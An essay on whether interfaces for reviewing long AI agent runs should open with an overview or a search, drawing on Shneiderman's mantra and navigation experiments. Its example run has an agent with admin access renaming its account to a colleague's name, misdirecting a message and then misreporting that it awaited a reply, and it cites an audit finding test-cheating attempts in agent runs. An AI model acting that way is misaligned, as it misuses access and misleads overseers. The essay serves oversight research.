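# Overview first or search first: the evidence, and what it means for finding one bad step in a long AI agent run

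## The 1996 advice and the task of reviewing an agent run

"Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand" is a rule for designing screens that display large collections of data. The screen opens with a reduced picture of the whole collection, lets the user narrow it down, and shows the full content of an item only when the user asks for it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman presented the rule in a short 1996 paper, *The Eyes Have It*, and called it the Visual Information-Seeking Mantra. It became standard in information visualisation, the design of interactive graphics for exploring data, although later authors cited it far more often than they tested it. Some designers of tools for very large collections instead had users start by searching for one item, then look at its surroundings and widen the view from there.

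The choice between these patterns now matters to people who check the work of AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, running commands, editing files or clicking through web pages. Its software keeps a record of what it did. When the work goes wrong, somebody may have to find where in that record the mistake happened.

### What Shneiderman wrote

*The Eyes Have It* summarizes design experience and contains no experiment on the mantra. Its evidence is Shneiderman's recollection of ten projects in which he rediscovered the principle. He prints the mantra ten times in a column, once for each project.

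The paper does report two small user studies, both of filtering tools. In one, 18 chemistry students using a table of elements worked faster and made fewer errors with sliders than with a fill-in form. In the other, 20 people with little experience of Boolean logic (queries with AND, OR and NOT) did better with a diagram of water flowing through filters than with a text interface. Neither study compared a screen that opens with an overview with one that doesn't. Shneiderman ends by saying that the new exploration tools "will have to be tamed and validated".

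A buyer looking for a house on a computer map might use all four actions in the mantra. The buyer opens a city map with a dot for each of 1,000 houses for sale (overview), enlarges one district (zoom), drags a slider to hide houses above a certain price (filter), and clicks on a remaining dot to see the address and floor plan (details-on-demand). Shneiderman lists three more tasks that the mantra leaves out. Relate means viewing relationships among items, such as finding other houses by the same builder. History means keeping a log of the user's actions, so that the buyer can undo the price limit and try another. Extract means saving the remaining dots, or the slider settings, for use elsewhere. He noted that most prototypes of the time lacked history and very few provided extraction. Relating items may matter more than zooming to someone reading an agent's record, because a bad result often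 traces back to something much earlier.

He describes an overview as a zoomed-out picture beside a pane of full detail, with a movable box in the picture that controls what the pane shows. This design is usually called overview+detail. He writes that it works for zoom factors of 3 to 30 and that larger factors need intermediate views. He also mentions the fisheye view, a single display that magnifies one area and shrinks the rest, but its prototypes only went up to a zoom factor of about 5.

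The 1996 paper's overview-first advice covers seven types of data, not only maps. One is 1-dimensional data, such as text documents and program source code, where the items are lines in a sequence. The record of an agent's work is mostly text in order, so it also belongs to this type, and the advice was meant for material like it.

Critics could, however, build on two passages in the paper. In the first, Shneiderman separates known-item search, where users look for a narrow set of items that meets a need they already understand well, from browsing, where they come to understand unexpected patterns in the collection. The mantra prescribes the same order of steps for both. In the second, he imagines a map of the United States on which a user can point at any of 1,000 cities, then concedes that a foreigner who knows the name New Orleans but not where the city is may do better with a scrolling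 alphabetical list. The list helps because it is ordered by name, the one thing this user knows about the city.

He also calls the mantra "only a starting point" in the abstract and again, in nearly the same words, just below the ten printed lines. In the discussion of overviews, however, he writes that visualisation interfaces support some overview strategy "or should", and he recommends adequate overview strategies as a criterion to look for. Readers therefore had some reason to take the mantra as a general rule.

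### What an agent run contains

An agent works in a loop in which the model reasons about what to do, acts, receives a result, and reasons again. A step is one action or message together with its result, and an agent run is the full record of the work on one task. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information in each step: the agent's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the concrete action it took (such as an edit to a file), and the observation the environment returned.

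*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example from a publicly released run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had the new name.

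The log of this run contains 201 events and 98 agent actions. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Both happened before the agent began waiting, so they are in roughly the first 17 turns. If an overview gave every turn the same height on the screen, more than four-fifths of it would show the agent waiting.

### How long runs are in late 2026

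Most runs in everyday use are short. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, from one week in June 2026. The median session had 15 calls to the model and 13 to tools, and lasted 4.2 minutes. The distribution has a very long tail, however: at the 90th percentile a session had about 100 model calls and 111 tool calls, and lasted about three hours. (They count each model call and each tool call as its own step. Since the two alternate almost one to one, a step in the sense used above is roughly a pair of them. A session may also hold several requests from the user, three at the median.)

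Runs in research collections tend to be long. The failed runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) average 28 steps on one set of software tasks and 33 on a set of command-line tasks, and the longest reach 200. Agents that operate desktop programs through screenshots need more steps. The runs in *AgentHorizon* (2026) have a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358.

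Step counts are a poor measure of how much there is to read. *Interlock* (2026) counts the recorded text itself in about 32,000 completed runs. The mean is about 84,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, over 42 tool calls, and the 95th percentile is about 172,000 tokens. By the common rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, the average run is about 60,000 words, the length of a short novel. If a screen holds 500 words, that is 120 screens, well above the factor of 30 that Shneiderman allowed for a single overview with a movable box, though he also cites compact displays of tens of thousands of lines of source code.

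At the extreme, *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents large software projects with time limits of two to ten hours. The median run used 7.6 million tokens and the largest 877 million. These figures greatly overstate how much a reviewer would have to read, because the software resends the accumulated record to the model at every call and the count includes each repeat. The models themselves wrote about half a per cent of the total, or around 150,000 tokens per run, and a reviewer would also have to read the tool results. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own agent works for more than ten hours and makes over 1,000 tool calls on hard tasks, and that the leading commercial models can keep going for days. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, an engineering guide from November 2026, covers agents whose tasks take days or weeks.

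The evaluation organisation METR tracks time horizons, most recently in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but these are a different measure. They express the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person would need for it, and an agent may finish such a task in a much shorter run or struggle through a much longer one. A long run can itself be a sign that something has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, and in one of the runs that Desai and colleagues collected, the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

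### One bad step, or none

The reviewer's job is to find the step where the run went wrong. The usual formal definition of that step is the decisive error, which *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines for failed runs. An error is decisive if replacing the mistaken action with a correct one, leaving everything before it unchanged and adjusting what follows, is alone enough to turn failure into success. A run can also contain several mistakes that do no lasting harm. If it contains more than one decisive error, the earliest counts.

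This is still the standard definition. *ReCast* (2026) restates it and clarifies that the system itself runs again from the corrected step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) words it more loosely, as the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure. Three annotators labelled the 184 failed runs for Zhang and colleagues by reading logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had visited. This took them 84 hours in total. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and they discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

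The definition gives a fairly clear answer in the Alex Turner run. If the agent had looked Alex up in the directory instead of renaming an account, it would probably have written to the right person. If it had renamed the account but then written to the right person, the task might also have succeeded. If those guesses are right, both errors are decisive, and the answer is the renaming because it came first.

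A search for the decisive error would also miss the second guess in a successful run. If the message had reached Alex and the server had started, the run would have counted as a success and had no decisive error, but an administrator's account would still have a colleague's name. A reviewer who cares about what agents do along the way would want to find that step too.

How hard it is to review a run depends on what the reviewer knows at the start. Someone with a complaint about a renamed account already has something specific to search for. Someone who knows only that the task failed doesn't know what kind of error to look for, so they have no obvious search term and must work back from the end of the run. That can be a long way. Huo and colleagues note that agents can fail silently, with no error message at the point of failure, and that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only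 at step 50.

A third reviewer checks a sample of runs without a complaint to start from, so there may be nothing to find. Desai and colleagues audited 1,300 runs for attempts to cheat the test and found at least one suspicious action in 13.8% of them. They regard that as a lower bound because some cheating leaves no trace. An auditor would still find nothing in about six of every seven of those runs, and would need a basis for deciding when to stop looking.

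The reviewer's screen could open with a summary of the run, a search box or the record itself, and each would help somewhat with the Alex Turner run. A summary would show in seconds that the agent had asked a colleague and got no reply, but if it relied on the agent's own messages, it would repeat the mistaken claim that Alex had received the question. A search for "Alex Turner" would probably find the renaming, the misdirected message and many reports of waiting, but only because the task happens to supply the right words. Someone reading from the top would reach the renaming within 17 turns. If the renaming and the misdirected message came halfway through a run of 1,000 tool calls, however, at the 2,000 tokens per call that *Interlock* implies, the reviewer would have to read a million tokens first, which would take about fifty hours.

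## What literature reviews found: often cited, rarely tested, loosely defined

In *Beyond Guidelines*, Craft and Cairns (2005) reviewed the works that had cited Shneiderman's paper in the nine years since he published the mantra. They found 52, ranging from journal articles to master's theses, and sorted them by subject. Thirty-four described new visualisation systems ("implementations"), seven proposed methods, six were evaluations, four were taxonomies (schemes for classifying visualisations) and one was a journal editorial. Craft and Cairns give 52 as a minimum and don't describe how they searched. Their list includes one article twice, so it has 51 works, two of which Shneiderman wrote or co-wrote.

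The implementation papers usually used the mantra as a justification. A few authors showed which feature of their system carried out each part of it. Many others called it an important starting point without saying what they had taken from it, and authors rarely explained why they had chosen it over another guideline.

Some evaluations used the mantra as a standard for judging displays instead of testing it. Wiss and Carr, for example, judged three 3D displays of hierarchies by whether each supported Shneiderman's seven tasks. This assumes that a good display should support all seven.

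Craft and Cairns conclude that no "reasonably obvious" study had validated Shneiderman's recommendations. They do point to a body of evidence for one part, filters that update the display as the user moves a slider.

A citation shows only that an author knew the mantra and thought it worth mentioning. The author may have used it to design the tool or added it while writing the paper, and the tool might have been just as good without it. Craft and Cairns go a little too far when they write that the existence of useful visualisations attests to the effectiveness of Shneiderman's techniques. To support that claim, they would need to know how many useful tools don't follow the mantra and how many useless ones do.

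### Does a description need validating?

Craft and Cairns also note a possible reply to their complaint. In a 1999 book he edited with Stuart Card and Jock Mackinlay, Shneiderman called his ideas "descriptive and explanatory" rather than prescriptive. If the mantra only describes how good designs tend to work, it may not need an experimental test.

This works for "descriptive", since Shneiderman's ten projects are some evidence for a description. "Explanatory" is harder to defend, because explaining a tool's success by its overview implies that the tool would have done worse without one. The 1996 paper was also partly prescriptive.

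The reply defends only Shneiderman. A designer who opens a screen with an overview "because of the mantra" is making a prediction about users, and that prediction needs evidence whatever Shneiderman meant. Scott-Brown (2018) notes in *Presenting Visualization Guideline Collections* that a guideline suggests what to do but makes no explicit claim about performance, so an experimenter has to choose a specific effect to measure, such as reading time, accuracy or recall. No single experiment could therefore validate the mantra as a whole.

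### How designers use the mantra

Parsons, Hung and colleagues surveyed 87 data visualization practitioners for *What Design Methods do DataVis Practitioners Know and Use?* (2020). At least half said they knew the mantra well, and at least half said they used it often or always. The same was true of nine other items on a list of 16 principles and concepts. One of the nine was working memory, which is a human ability and hardly a rule designers can follow, so "using" a principle may have meant little more than keeping it in mind.

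Interviews support this. For *Understanding Data Visualization Design Practice*, Parsons (2021) interviewed 20 designers, 18 of whom had taken the survey. They shared no fixed order of work, many judged by intuition whether a design was going well, and they recalled individual principles when a situation seemed to need them. Parsons names the mantra among the guidelines that interested them, but the detailed questions covered two other concepts, so it is a guess that they treat the mantra this loosely too. *Considering the Role of Guidelines in Visualization Design Practice*, by Parsons and Shukla, quotes a designer who had absorbed such principles over the years and liked to think of applying them "subconsciously". Parsons and Shukla complain that researchers keep proposing guidelines but seldom study how designers use them.

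Researchers have also become more open about exceptions. In *Studying Visualization Guidelines According to Grounded Theory*, Diehl, Kraus and colleagues (2020) note that some applications work better with "details first", and that these cases helped researchers understand why the mantra works when it does. They also write that the "zoom" part has a mathematical proof, though a proof about zooming can't show what a screen should display first. They coded all 248 posts on an online forum about visualisation guidelines and found that only 3.6%, about nine posts, dealt with advice that holds under certain conditions. But more than half the posts came from one university assignment, so they reflect the views of students more than those of working designers.

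Kim, Myers and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Divide*, made a much larger attempt to match advice with evidence. They compared 390 guidelines from blogs, style guides and books with 235 studies of user performance, and found that some of the guidelines conflicted with the studies. They left out broad recommendations, such as making visualisations interactive, so they would probably have left out the mantra too.

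None of this seems to have hurt the mantra's reputation. *Time Series Information Visualization* (2025), a review of tools for data that changes over time, still ranks it among the most remarkable and widely recognised concepts in visual data exploration. It also cites Craft and Cairns for their account of zooming as a kind of filtering.

*CrossCode* (2023) applies the mantra to the step-by-step execution of a computer program, which is closer to an agent run. It presents the mantra as four things users should be able to do, in no set order: get an overview, zoom, filter and see details. A tool that opened with a search box and offered an overview later would satisfy this version but break Shneiderman's original.

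Two papers examine visualisation guidance more generally. *A Critical Reflection on the Values and Assumptions in Data Visualization* (Saharan, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that everyone reads a display in much the same way, but the five standard texts it analyses don't include Shneiderman's. *Data Visualization Style Guides in Practice* (2026) reports interviews with nine people who write or maintain such guides. The study used interviews because public documents often don't reveal why an organisation adopted its guidance or when people adapt it, a limitation that citations share.

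### Overview and overviewing

Hornbæk and Hertzum (2011), in *The notion of overview in information visualization*, looked into what researchers meant by the first word of the mantra. They started with all 3,945 papers that three journals and two conferences published from 2000 to 2008. Ninety-nine had "overview" in the title or abstract, and 60 of these were about overviews in the relevant sense. The 60 papers contained 1,391 sentences with the word, and both authors classified every one. They compared notes on the first fifth and coded the rest independently, with a kappa of 0.82 for the main classification. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

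In 1,126 of the sentences (81%), "overview" meant a part of the screen. In 190 (14%) it meant something the user gains, and the remaining 75 (5%) were unclear or used the word in another sense. Hornbæk and Hertzum call the first sense "overview" and the second "overviewing".

*Multimodal analogs to infer humanities visualization requirements* (2022) uses "overviewing" for what shoppers learn as they enter a clothes shop and look around: men's and women's clothes are on different sides, and new stock is at one end and old stock at the other. The overview is the layout itself, which is there even for a shopper who walks in staring at a phone and does no overviewing.

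The 81% is a share of sentences, about 23 per paper on average, so it doesn't show how many researchers overlooked users. Papers that describe a screen with an overview pane have to name the pane repeatedly, which raises the figure. Hornbæk and Hertzum also concede that by searching for one word they may have missed papers that wrote about "the big picture" instead. It is probably more telling that most of the 60 papers never defined the term. Nine referred to the mantra for a definition, although it recommends an overview without defining one.

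Hornbæk and Hertzum therefore wrote their own definition as a single sentence with slots to fill in. Their definition, paraphrased, is that an overview is an awareness of some *aspect* of a body of information. The user acquires it by some *process* at some *time*, and it is useful for some *task* with some *outcome*. It comes from a *visualisation* that *shrinks* the information in some way. The table lists the options for each slot, with the number of sentences that mention each option, and applies the slot to a reviewer of an agent run.

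| Slot | Options (number of sentences) | For a reviewer of an agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect | content (27), structure (31), changes (4) | which commands the agent ran; how its attempts divide up the run; what it altered |
| Process | noticing cues at a glance (9), taking in what the display shows (67), working it out actively (52) | spotting a red mark; reading a summary; comparing steps |
| Time | at the start of a task (32), throughout it (31) | before opening any step; while moving between steps |
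| Task | monitoring (2), navigating (5), exploring (10), understanding (9), planning (2) | watching a live run; reaching a known step; looking for odd ones; explaining a failure; deciding what to check next |
| Outcome | good performance (24), satisfaction (16) | finding the right step quickly; feeling confident |
| Shrinking | everything by the same factor (12), keeping some features and dropping others (35) | a thumbnail of the whole log; a list of file edits only |
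| Visualisation | static (310), updated when the user acts elsewhere (25), open to changes by the user (29) | a fixed outline; an outline that follows a filter; an outline in which the reviewer can mark steps |

The mantra leaves most of the meaning of "overview" undefined. Hornbæk and Hertzum interpret "overview first" as an awareness of some unspecified aspect of the information, acquired when starting a task. In the papers they reviewed, 32 sentences placed the overview at the start of the task and 31 placed it throughout.

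They also identify an assumption that researchers rarely stated: "if an overview is provided, successful overviewing ensues". It shows in the wording of many papers, where a display "gives" or "provides" users with an overview as if they had nothing to do themselves. The assumption also affects the experiments. Of the 24 papers that reported laboratory experiments, only 11 measured anything close to users' awareness, such as what they remembered or how good a plan they made. The others used simpler measures such as speed and errors, which can't show whether any overviewing took place.

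The assumption would fail in the Alex Turner run if the summary repeated the agent's mistake, because the reviewer would have an overview and still misunderstand what happened.

The mantra adds the idea that the overview comes first. Hornbæk and Hertzum contrast this with the views of two other well-known writers on visualisation. Robert Spence allows users to move back and forth between overview and detail, while Edward Tufte doesn't oppose the two and advises designers to add detail to clarify. Hornbæk and Hertzum think people often build an awareness of the whole as they work and have to keep rebuilding it. If so, a reviewer who starts from one suspicious command and reads outwards could understand the run well without opening a summary.

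### What a fair test would need

Sixteen of the papers in Hornbæk and Hertzum's review compared an overview with a baseline, making 23 comparisons in all. Users tended to prefer having an overview, but it made them faster in only 11 of the 22 comparisons that measured time. Two of the sixteen papers, from 2001 and 2002, are not on Craft and Cairns's list, so a search by citation had missed relevant experiments.

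Even clear results would have left the mantra largely untested. The usual baselines were displays with detail only, displays for panning and zooming, and plain scrolling. Comparing against these can show whether an overview helps, but not whether it should come first, because the baseline groups never got one. To test the order, an experimenter would give every reviewer the same summary, search box and full record, and vary only which one the screen opens with. The summary would also need to be reasonably good, or the experiment would mostly measure the effects of its mistakes.

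The choice of task could determine the result. The navigation tasks in the review were short, with a median of 80 seconds, and many involved finding an item the participant could already name. That differs from the task of a reviewer who knows only that a run failed. The best display can differ even between noticing a problem and explaining it. Hornbæk and Hertzum describe an experiment by Catherine Burns on industrial process control, in which people detected anomalies sooner when the information was spread over four displays, but diagnosed them faster and more accurately with a single integrated display. An experiment on agent runs should therefore vary what reviewers know at the start, from a specific complaint to nothing, and include some runs in which nothing went wrong.

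Time and accuracy are the obvious measures, and on the clean runs accuracy means not flagging any step as bad. Preference needs its own measure, since people can like an overview that doesn't make them faster. Overviewing is harder to measure, but Hornbæk and Hertzum suggest borrowing a method from research on situation awareness, in which the experimenter interrupts the work and asks questions about it. The experimenter might ask a reviewer which accounts the agent had changed so far, or whether it had deleted anything. The second question matters most to an auditor, who has to know what is absent from a run before deciding to stop looking.

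## Experiments with maps, trees and networks

Overviews made people faster in only half of the timed comparisons that Hornbæk and Hertzum counted. The individual experiments give some idea of when an overview helps. In the most direct experiments, people do similar tasks with and without an overview, while the rest of the display stays the same. Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant (2002) did this with maps in *Navigation Patterns and Usability of Zoomable User Interfaces*.

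### The same map with and without an overview

Thirty-two people, most of them computer science or engineering students, worked with maps of Washington State and Montana. They could pan (slide the map) and zoom in by a factor of up to 20. One version of the software added an overview of the whole state in the top right corner, one-sixteenth the size of the main view. The overview contained a box that people could move, or resize to zoom. Each person did ten tasks with one version on one map, then ten with the other version on the other map.

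Five of the ten tasks named a place and its county. One asked which state park lies north of the city of Ione in Pend Oreille County. The other five required scanning a larger area, such as finding the two biggest national parks in the state. Hornbæk and colleagues expected the overview to speed up scanning and comparing, because people could use it to jump between places and keep track of where they had already looked.

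The results didn't support this. Accuracy was about the same with both versions. On the Montana map, the average task took 107.8 seconds without the overview and 105.9 with it, a negligible difference. On the Washington map, it took 68.8 seconds without the overview and 84.2 with it. (The paper reports this as 22% faster without the overview, but the overview added 22% to the time, and leaving it out saved 18%.) Two of the Washington tasks showed a significant difference on their own, and each took about 40 seconds longer with the overview. One asked people to compare places and the other to find the first airport east of a certain county, both kinds of task that the overview should have helped with.

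Even so, 26 of the 32 people preferred the version with the overview. They rated it significantly higher on four of seven scales, including how easy it was to keep track of objects. The most common reason they gave was that they could see where they were on the map.

After using each version, people also tried to write down places from memory. On the Washington map they remembered more places without the overview, although a second test, of recognising cities, showed only a marginal difference. Memory is a rough measure of how well people grasped the map as a whole, and the overview seems to have made their grasp of this map slightly worse.

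Hornbæk and colleagues think the Washington map already guided people well enough. The names of its 39 counties were readable on the full map, city names reached normal size at a magnification of 5, and landmark names at 10. Someone looking for the city of Ione could zoom in on its county, Pend Oreille, and look for the city there. On the Montana map, all 806 labels reached normal size at a magnification of 7, so the full map had few readable labels to guide people. If the main view has good labels, it works as an overview whenever the user zooms out, and a separate overview pane mostly repeats it.

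This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the two maps differ in content as well as in layers. Hornbæk and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed four maps to separate the effects of content and layers. The Washington result is also uncertain. Nobody used both versions on the same map, so it compares 16 people with 16 others, and the slowest person in the study took 3.4 times as long per task as the fastest. The test for a difference between the maps was only just significant at the usual 5% level.

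### The cost of switching panes

The software logged people moving or resizing the overview's box in 55% of the 320 tasks where they had an overview. Those tasks took 20% longer than tasks where they left it alone (103.9 seconds against 86.3). Tasks with more switches between the panes also tended to take longer, with a rank correlation of 0.40.

Switching between the two pictures might slow people down because they have to move the mouse across the screen and work out how the pictures correspond. This overview was also awkward to control, since its box shrank to 13 by 10 pixels at full magnification. At least eight people tried to use one pane's mouse commands in the other.

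But the logs can't show that using the overview caused the delay. People chose when to use it, and they may have turned to it when a task was going badly. They often began in the main view and moved to the overview later, which fits this explanation. A task that takes longer for any other reason also leaves more time for switching. The comparison between the two versions avoids this problem because the version each person used on each map was assigned at random. However, it measures the effect of having an overview available, whether or not people used it.

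Hornbæk and colleagues also considered whether the overview distracted people, but they think this is less likely, because tasks in which people didn't touch the overview took about as long as tasks in the version without one. That argument has the same problem. If people mostly ignored the overview in easy tasks, those tasks should have been quicker than average, and distraction could have cancelled out the difference.

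Some better evidence that switching has a cost comes from people who avoid it when they can. Lam and Munzner (2010), in *A Guide to Visual Multi-Level Interface Design*, compared the results of 22 experiments on displays with more than one level of detail. In one of these, people searched a large collection of line graphs, most of which the display had compressed. They could press a key to expand all the graphs to full size, which removed the overview, and they did so in 58% of trials. (Lam and Munzner also write that 45% of participants in the map study didn't actively use the overview. The figure refers to tasks, and only two people never used it.)

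People also liked an overview that made no difference to their speed in an experiment by Nekrasovski and colleagues, described in *A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces* (Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson, 2008). They navigated a large tree diagram, and rated the work as less physically demanding and more enjoyable with the overview. Those may be good reasons to want one, especially in a job that lasts hours rather than the minute or two of a typical experiment.

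### Overviews compared with scrolling

Overviews clearly helped in two older experiments. Beard and Walker (1990) used a tree diagram of 280 words in order. They compared scrollbars with two kinds of overview, one with a box that people could drag and another with a box they could also resize. People were significantly faster with an overview at finding a given word and at moving repeatedly from one side of the tree to the other.

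North and Shneiderman (2000) had 18 people browse census data on US states and counties, presented as text. One version had only a detail pane, a second added an overview, and a third also linked the two panes, so that people could go from a state in the overview straight to its data. People worked 30 to 80% faster with the linked panes than with the detail pane alone, depending on the task, and were more satisfied. Cockburn and colleagues conclude from the study that overview+detail works best when the panes are linked.

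Hornbæk and colleagues point out that people without an overview in these two older experiments had to navigate with scrollbars. They couldn't see the whole collection at once, and had to scroll past everything between their current position and their target. In the map study, people without an overview could zoom out to see the whole state, then zoom in somewhere else. The overview therefore replaced a much worse way of navigating in the older experiments than in the map study.

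The overviews also differed in content. Lam and Munzner note that people could do some of North and Shneiderman's tasks with the overview alone. They suspect that the small overview in the map study had too little detail for its tasks, so people had to return to the main view for the answer.

A reviewer who can only scroll through an agent run is much like Beard and Walker's scrollbar users, and would probably gain a lot from an outline with links to the steps. A reviewer who can already collapse the whole run into a list of one-line steps and reopen it at another point has less to gain from a second pane.

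### When the overview can't identify the target

In the map study, half the tasks named the place to look for. A reviewer who knows only that a run failed has no name to look for, and may have to open one step after another to find the bad one. *Pointing and Beyond* (Pietriga, Appert and Beaudouin-Lafon, 2007) describes an experiment designed to isolate this kind of search.

Twelve people looked for the one square in a grid of nine that had rounded corners instead of sharp ones. The difference was visible only at high magnification, so the overview showed where the squares were but not which one was the target. People zoomed in on a square, pressed a key to reveal its corners, and moved on to another if they were sharp.

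To keep luck out of the results, the software picked the target during the search. It counted the squares that the person had inspected and rounded the corners of, say, the fifth one, whichever square that was. Pietriga and colleagues could then measure how the time grew with the number of squares inspected. It grew in a nearly straight line, so they could split it into a fixed part and an amount for each square.

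| Technique | Average time | Fixed part | Added by each square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and zoom with an overview | 14.8 s | 7.8 s | 1.3 s |
| Magnified view in a movable window | 17 s | 8.5 s | 1.7 s |
| Fisheye lens that magnifies the area around the cursor | 18 s | 8.2 s | 2.0 s |
| Pan and zoom alone | 21.2 s | 5.1 s | 3.2 s |

The overview did best because people could keep the main view magnified and drag the box to the next square. With pan and zoom alone, they had to zoom out, move across and zoom in again each time. Pietriga and colleagues had also predicted that the overview would beat the lens and the movable window, because its magnified view was much larger and so easier to place over a square.

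People took longer to get started when they had the overview, because they first adjusted the position and magnification to make later moves easy. Based on the fitted lines, someone who found the target in the first square would have been slightly faster with pan and zoom alone (8.3 seconds against 9.1). With two or more squares to inspect, the overview was faster. Nine of the twelve people also liked it best.

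Cockburn and colleagues point out that this contradicts the map study. Pietriga and colleagues describe the map study as further support for the overview, when it found the opposite. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A person looking for Ione knew the county and could go more or less straight there, so an overview had few long moves to shorten. The labels on the Washington map also helped people find their way, while the squares had no labels.

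The nine squares are a fair model of one problem in reviewing agent runs. An outline might list fifty file edits without showing which one is wrong, so the reviewer has to open them in turn. The experiment suggests that the outline would get the reviewer from one edit to the next faster. But the saving over pan and zoom was only 1.9 seconds per square, because people could judge a square at a glance. If a reviewer needs a minute to judge each edit, the same saving is about 3% of the time spent. To make much difference, an outline would have to reduce the number of edits the reviewer needs to open.

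The experiment also made the candidates easy to find, because all nine squares were the same size, in a regular grid, and visible together from one position. Pietriga and colleagues warn against applying the result to every kind of search. A reviewer of an agent run often doesn't know which steps are candidates, and a bad step may not be an edit.

### When the display marks the target

Jakobsen and Hornbæk (2011), in *Sizing Up Visualizations*, tested whether the best technique depends on screen size. Nineteen people used city maps on displays of 0.17, 1.5 and 13.8 megapixels, the largest made of six monitors. The three interfaces were an overview beside a detail view with fixed magnification, zooming without an overview, and a fisheye lens. The overview therefore replaced zooming in this experiment, whereas the earlier map study combined the two.

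Tasks took an average of 7.9 seconds with the overview, 9.6 with zooming and 14.9 with the fisheye lens. The overview's advantage over zooming came from one type of task, in which people had to find the most expensive of three houses. This took 9.1 seconds with the overview and 12.9 with zooming. The overview had no such advantage when people had to find a single target or follow a road. Jakobsen and Hornbæk explain the result much as Pietriga and colleagues do, saying that once the mouse was in the overview, people could move between houses with little effort.

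Average task time fell from 15.1 seconds on the smallest display to 8.6 on the middle one, but was no lower on the largest, at 8.8. With zooming, people spent 17% of their time on the initial search for the target on the largest display, up from 7% on the middle one. With the overview, that share hardly changed. The fisheye lens was especially slow on the smallest display, where tasks took 24.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 with the overview.

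On that smallest display, the detail view was 85 times as magnified as the overview, nearly three times the limit of 30 that Shneiderman gave for such a design. People could still work quickly because a pulsing ring marked every target at every magnification, even when the target was too small to see. A thumbnail of a very long agent run might work the same way if software marked the suspicious steps, but its usefulness would depend mainly on whether the software marked the right ones.

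An earlier experiment shows more clearly what people can do with a mark alone and what they need its surroundings for. In *Comparing Fisheye and Full-Zoom Techniques for Navigation of Hierarchically Clustered Networks* (Schaffer, Zuo and colleagues, 1993), 20 people played the part of telephone technicians. They had to find a broken line in a network of 154 nodes, grouped into nested clusters, and then route a connection around the break. In the full-zoom version, opening a cluster filled the screen with it. In the fisheye version, the opened cluster grew while the rest of the network shrank but stayed visible.

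People finished in 102 seconds on average with the fisheye view and 161 with full zoom. They also opened fewer clusters with the fisheye view, about 6 compared with 11. But they located the break in much the same way with both views. The display coloured the broken line red and showed at each level which cluster contained it, so people followed the red line down. Locating the break took them 4.5 operations on average, and the minimum was 4.

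The fisheye view helped with the repair. To find a good route, people had to know how nearby nodes connected. With full zoom, they lost track of where they were and forgot which nodes they had already examined. A third of the correct routes made with the fisheye view were close to the shortest possible, compared with none of those made with full zoom.

Cockburn and colleagues note that the fisheye version let people keep several clusters open at once and the full-zoom version didn't, so the gain may have come from that rather than from the shrunken surroundings. Either way, people did better when they could see several parts of the network together. Similarly, a reviewer working out what went wrong could view a suspicious step together with the steps around it, or with the earlier steps it depends on. That could help even if an alarm or a complaint had already led them to the right part of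 the run.

### What the task needs from each level

Lam and Munzner's synthesis of 22 experiments gives a rule that explains many of these results. An extra level of detail is worth having if it shows something the task needs. Otherwise, people spend time and effort switching between levels for no benefit. Three of the experiments, including the map study and the one by Nekrasovski and colleagues, added an overview to a display that already had zooming, and none found that it made people faster. However, the synthesis doesn't include the experiment by Pietriga and colleagues, which found a large gain from the same addition.

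In the experiment with line graphs, an overview helped people find the highest peak in the collection, because a single tall peak was easy to see in the compressed graphs. It didn't help them find a particular shape with three peaks, which was too complex to recognise at that size, so they went back to the full-size graphs.

The rule also covers the choice between showing two levels together and zooming from one to the other. Lam and Munzner found that zooming was usually good enough when the answer and the clues were both at one level. When either was spread across levels, people did better with both levels on the screen. Memory seems to be one reason. In an experiment by Plumlee and Ware, people had to match clusters of three-dimensional objects in different places. Zooming worked for small clusters, but with more than about five objects, people could not remember them between views, and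 separate windows worked better.

Pirolli and colleagues compared an ordinary file browser with a fisheye view of a large tree. The fisheye view did well when the labels near the top gave strong hints about what lay below them. When the hints were weak, it did badly, and people had to search through a crowded display of uninformative labels. An outline of an agent run could have the same problem if most of its lines read "edited file" or "ran command".

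Lam and Munzner based their rule on a qualitative reading of experiments that differed in many ways, and they say they may have misread some of them. According to the rule, zooming should have been good enough in five of the experiments. Three fit the rule, but in the other two the fisheye view had an advantage. Lam and Munzner suggest other explanations for both.

In the Alex Turner run, how the rule applies depends on the reviewer's question. A reviewer with a complaint about a renamed account needs to find one command, which shows what happened. A reviewer explaining why the task failed needs the original instruction, the renaming, the misdirected message and the long wait that followed. These are far apart in the record, so it would help to keep a short list of them in view while reading each one in full.

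### Opening screens and search boxes

These experiments also don't settle whether an overview should come first. In the map study, both versions began every task with a picture of the whole state, and in the telephone experiment, both began with the same picture of the network's top level. So even the people "without" an overview took the first step of the mantra. If the overview slowed people down on the Washington map, that is evidence against keeping a second pane on the screen all the time, but not against starting with a view of the whole.

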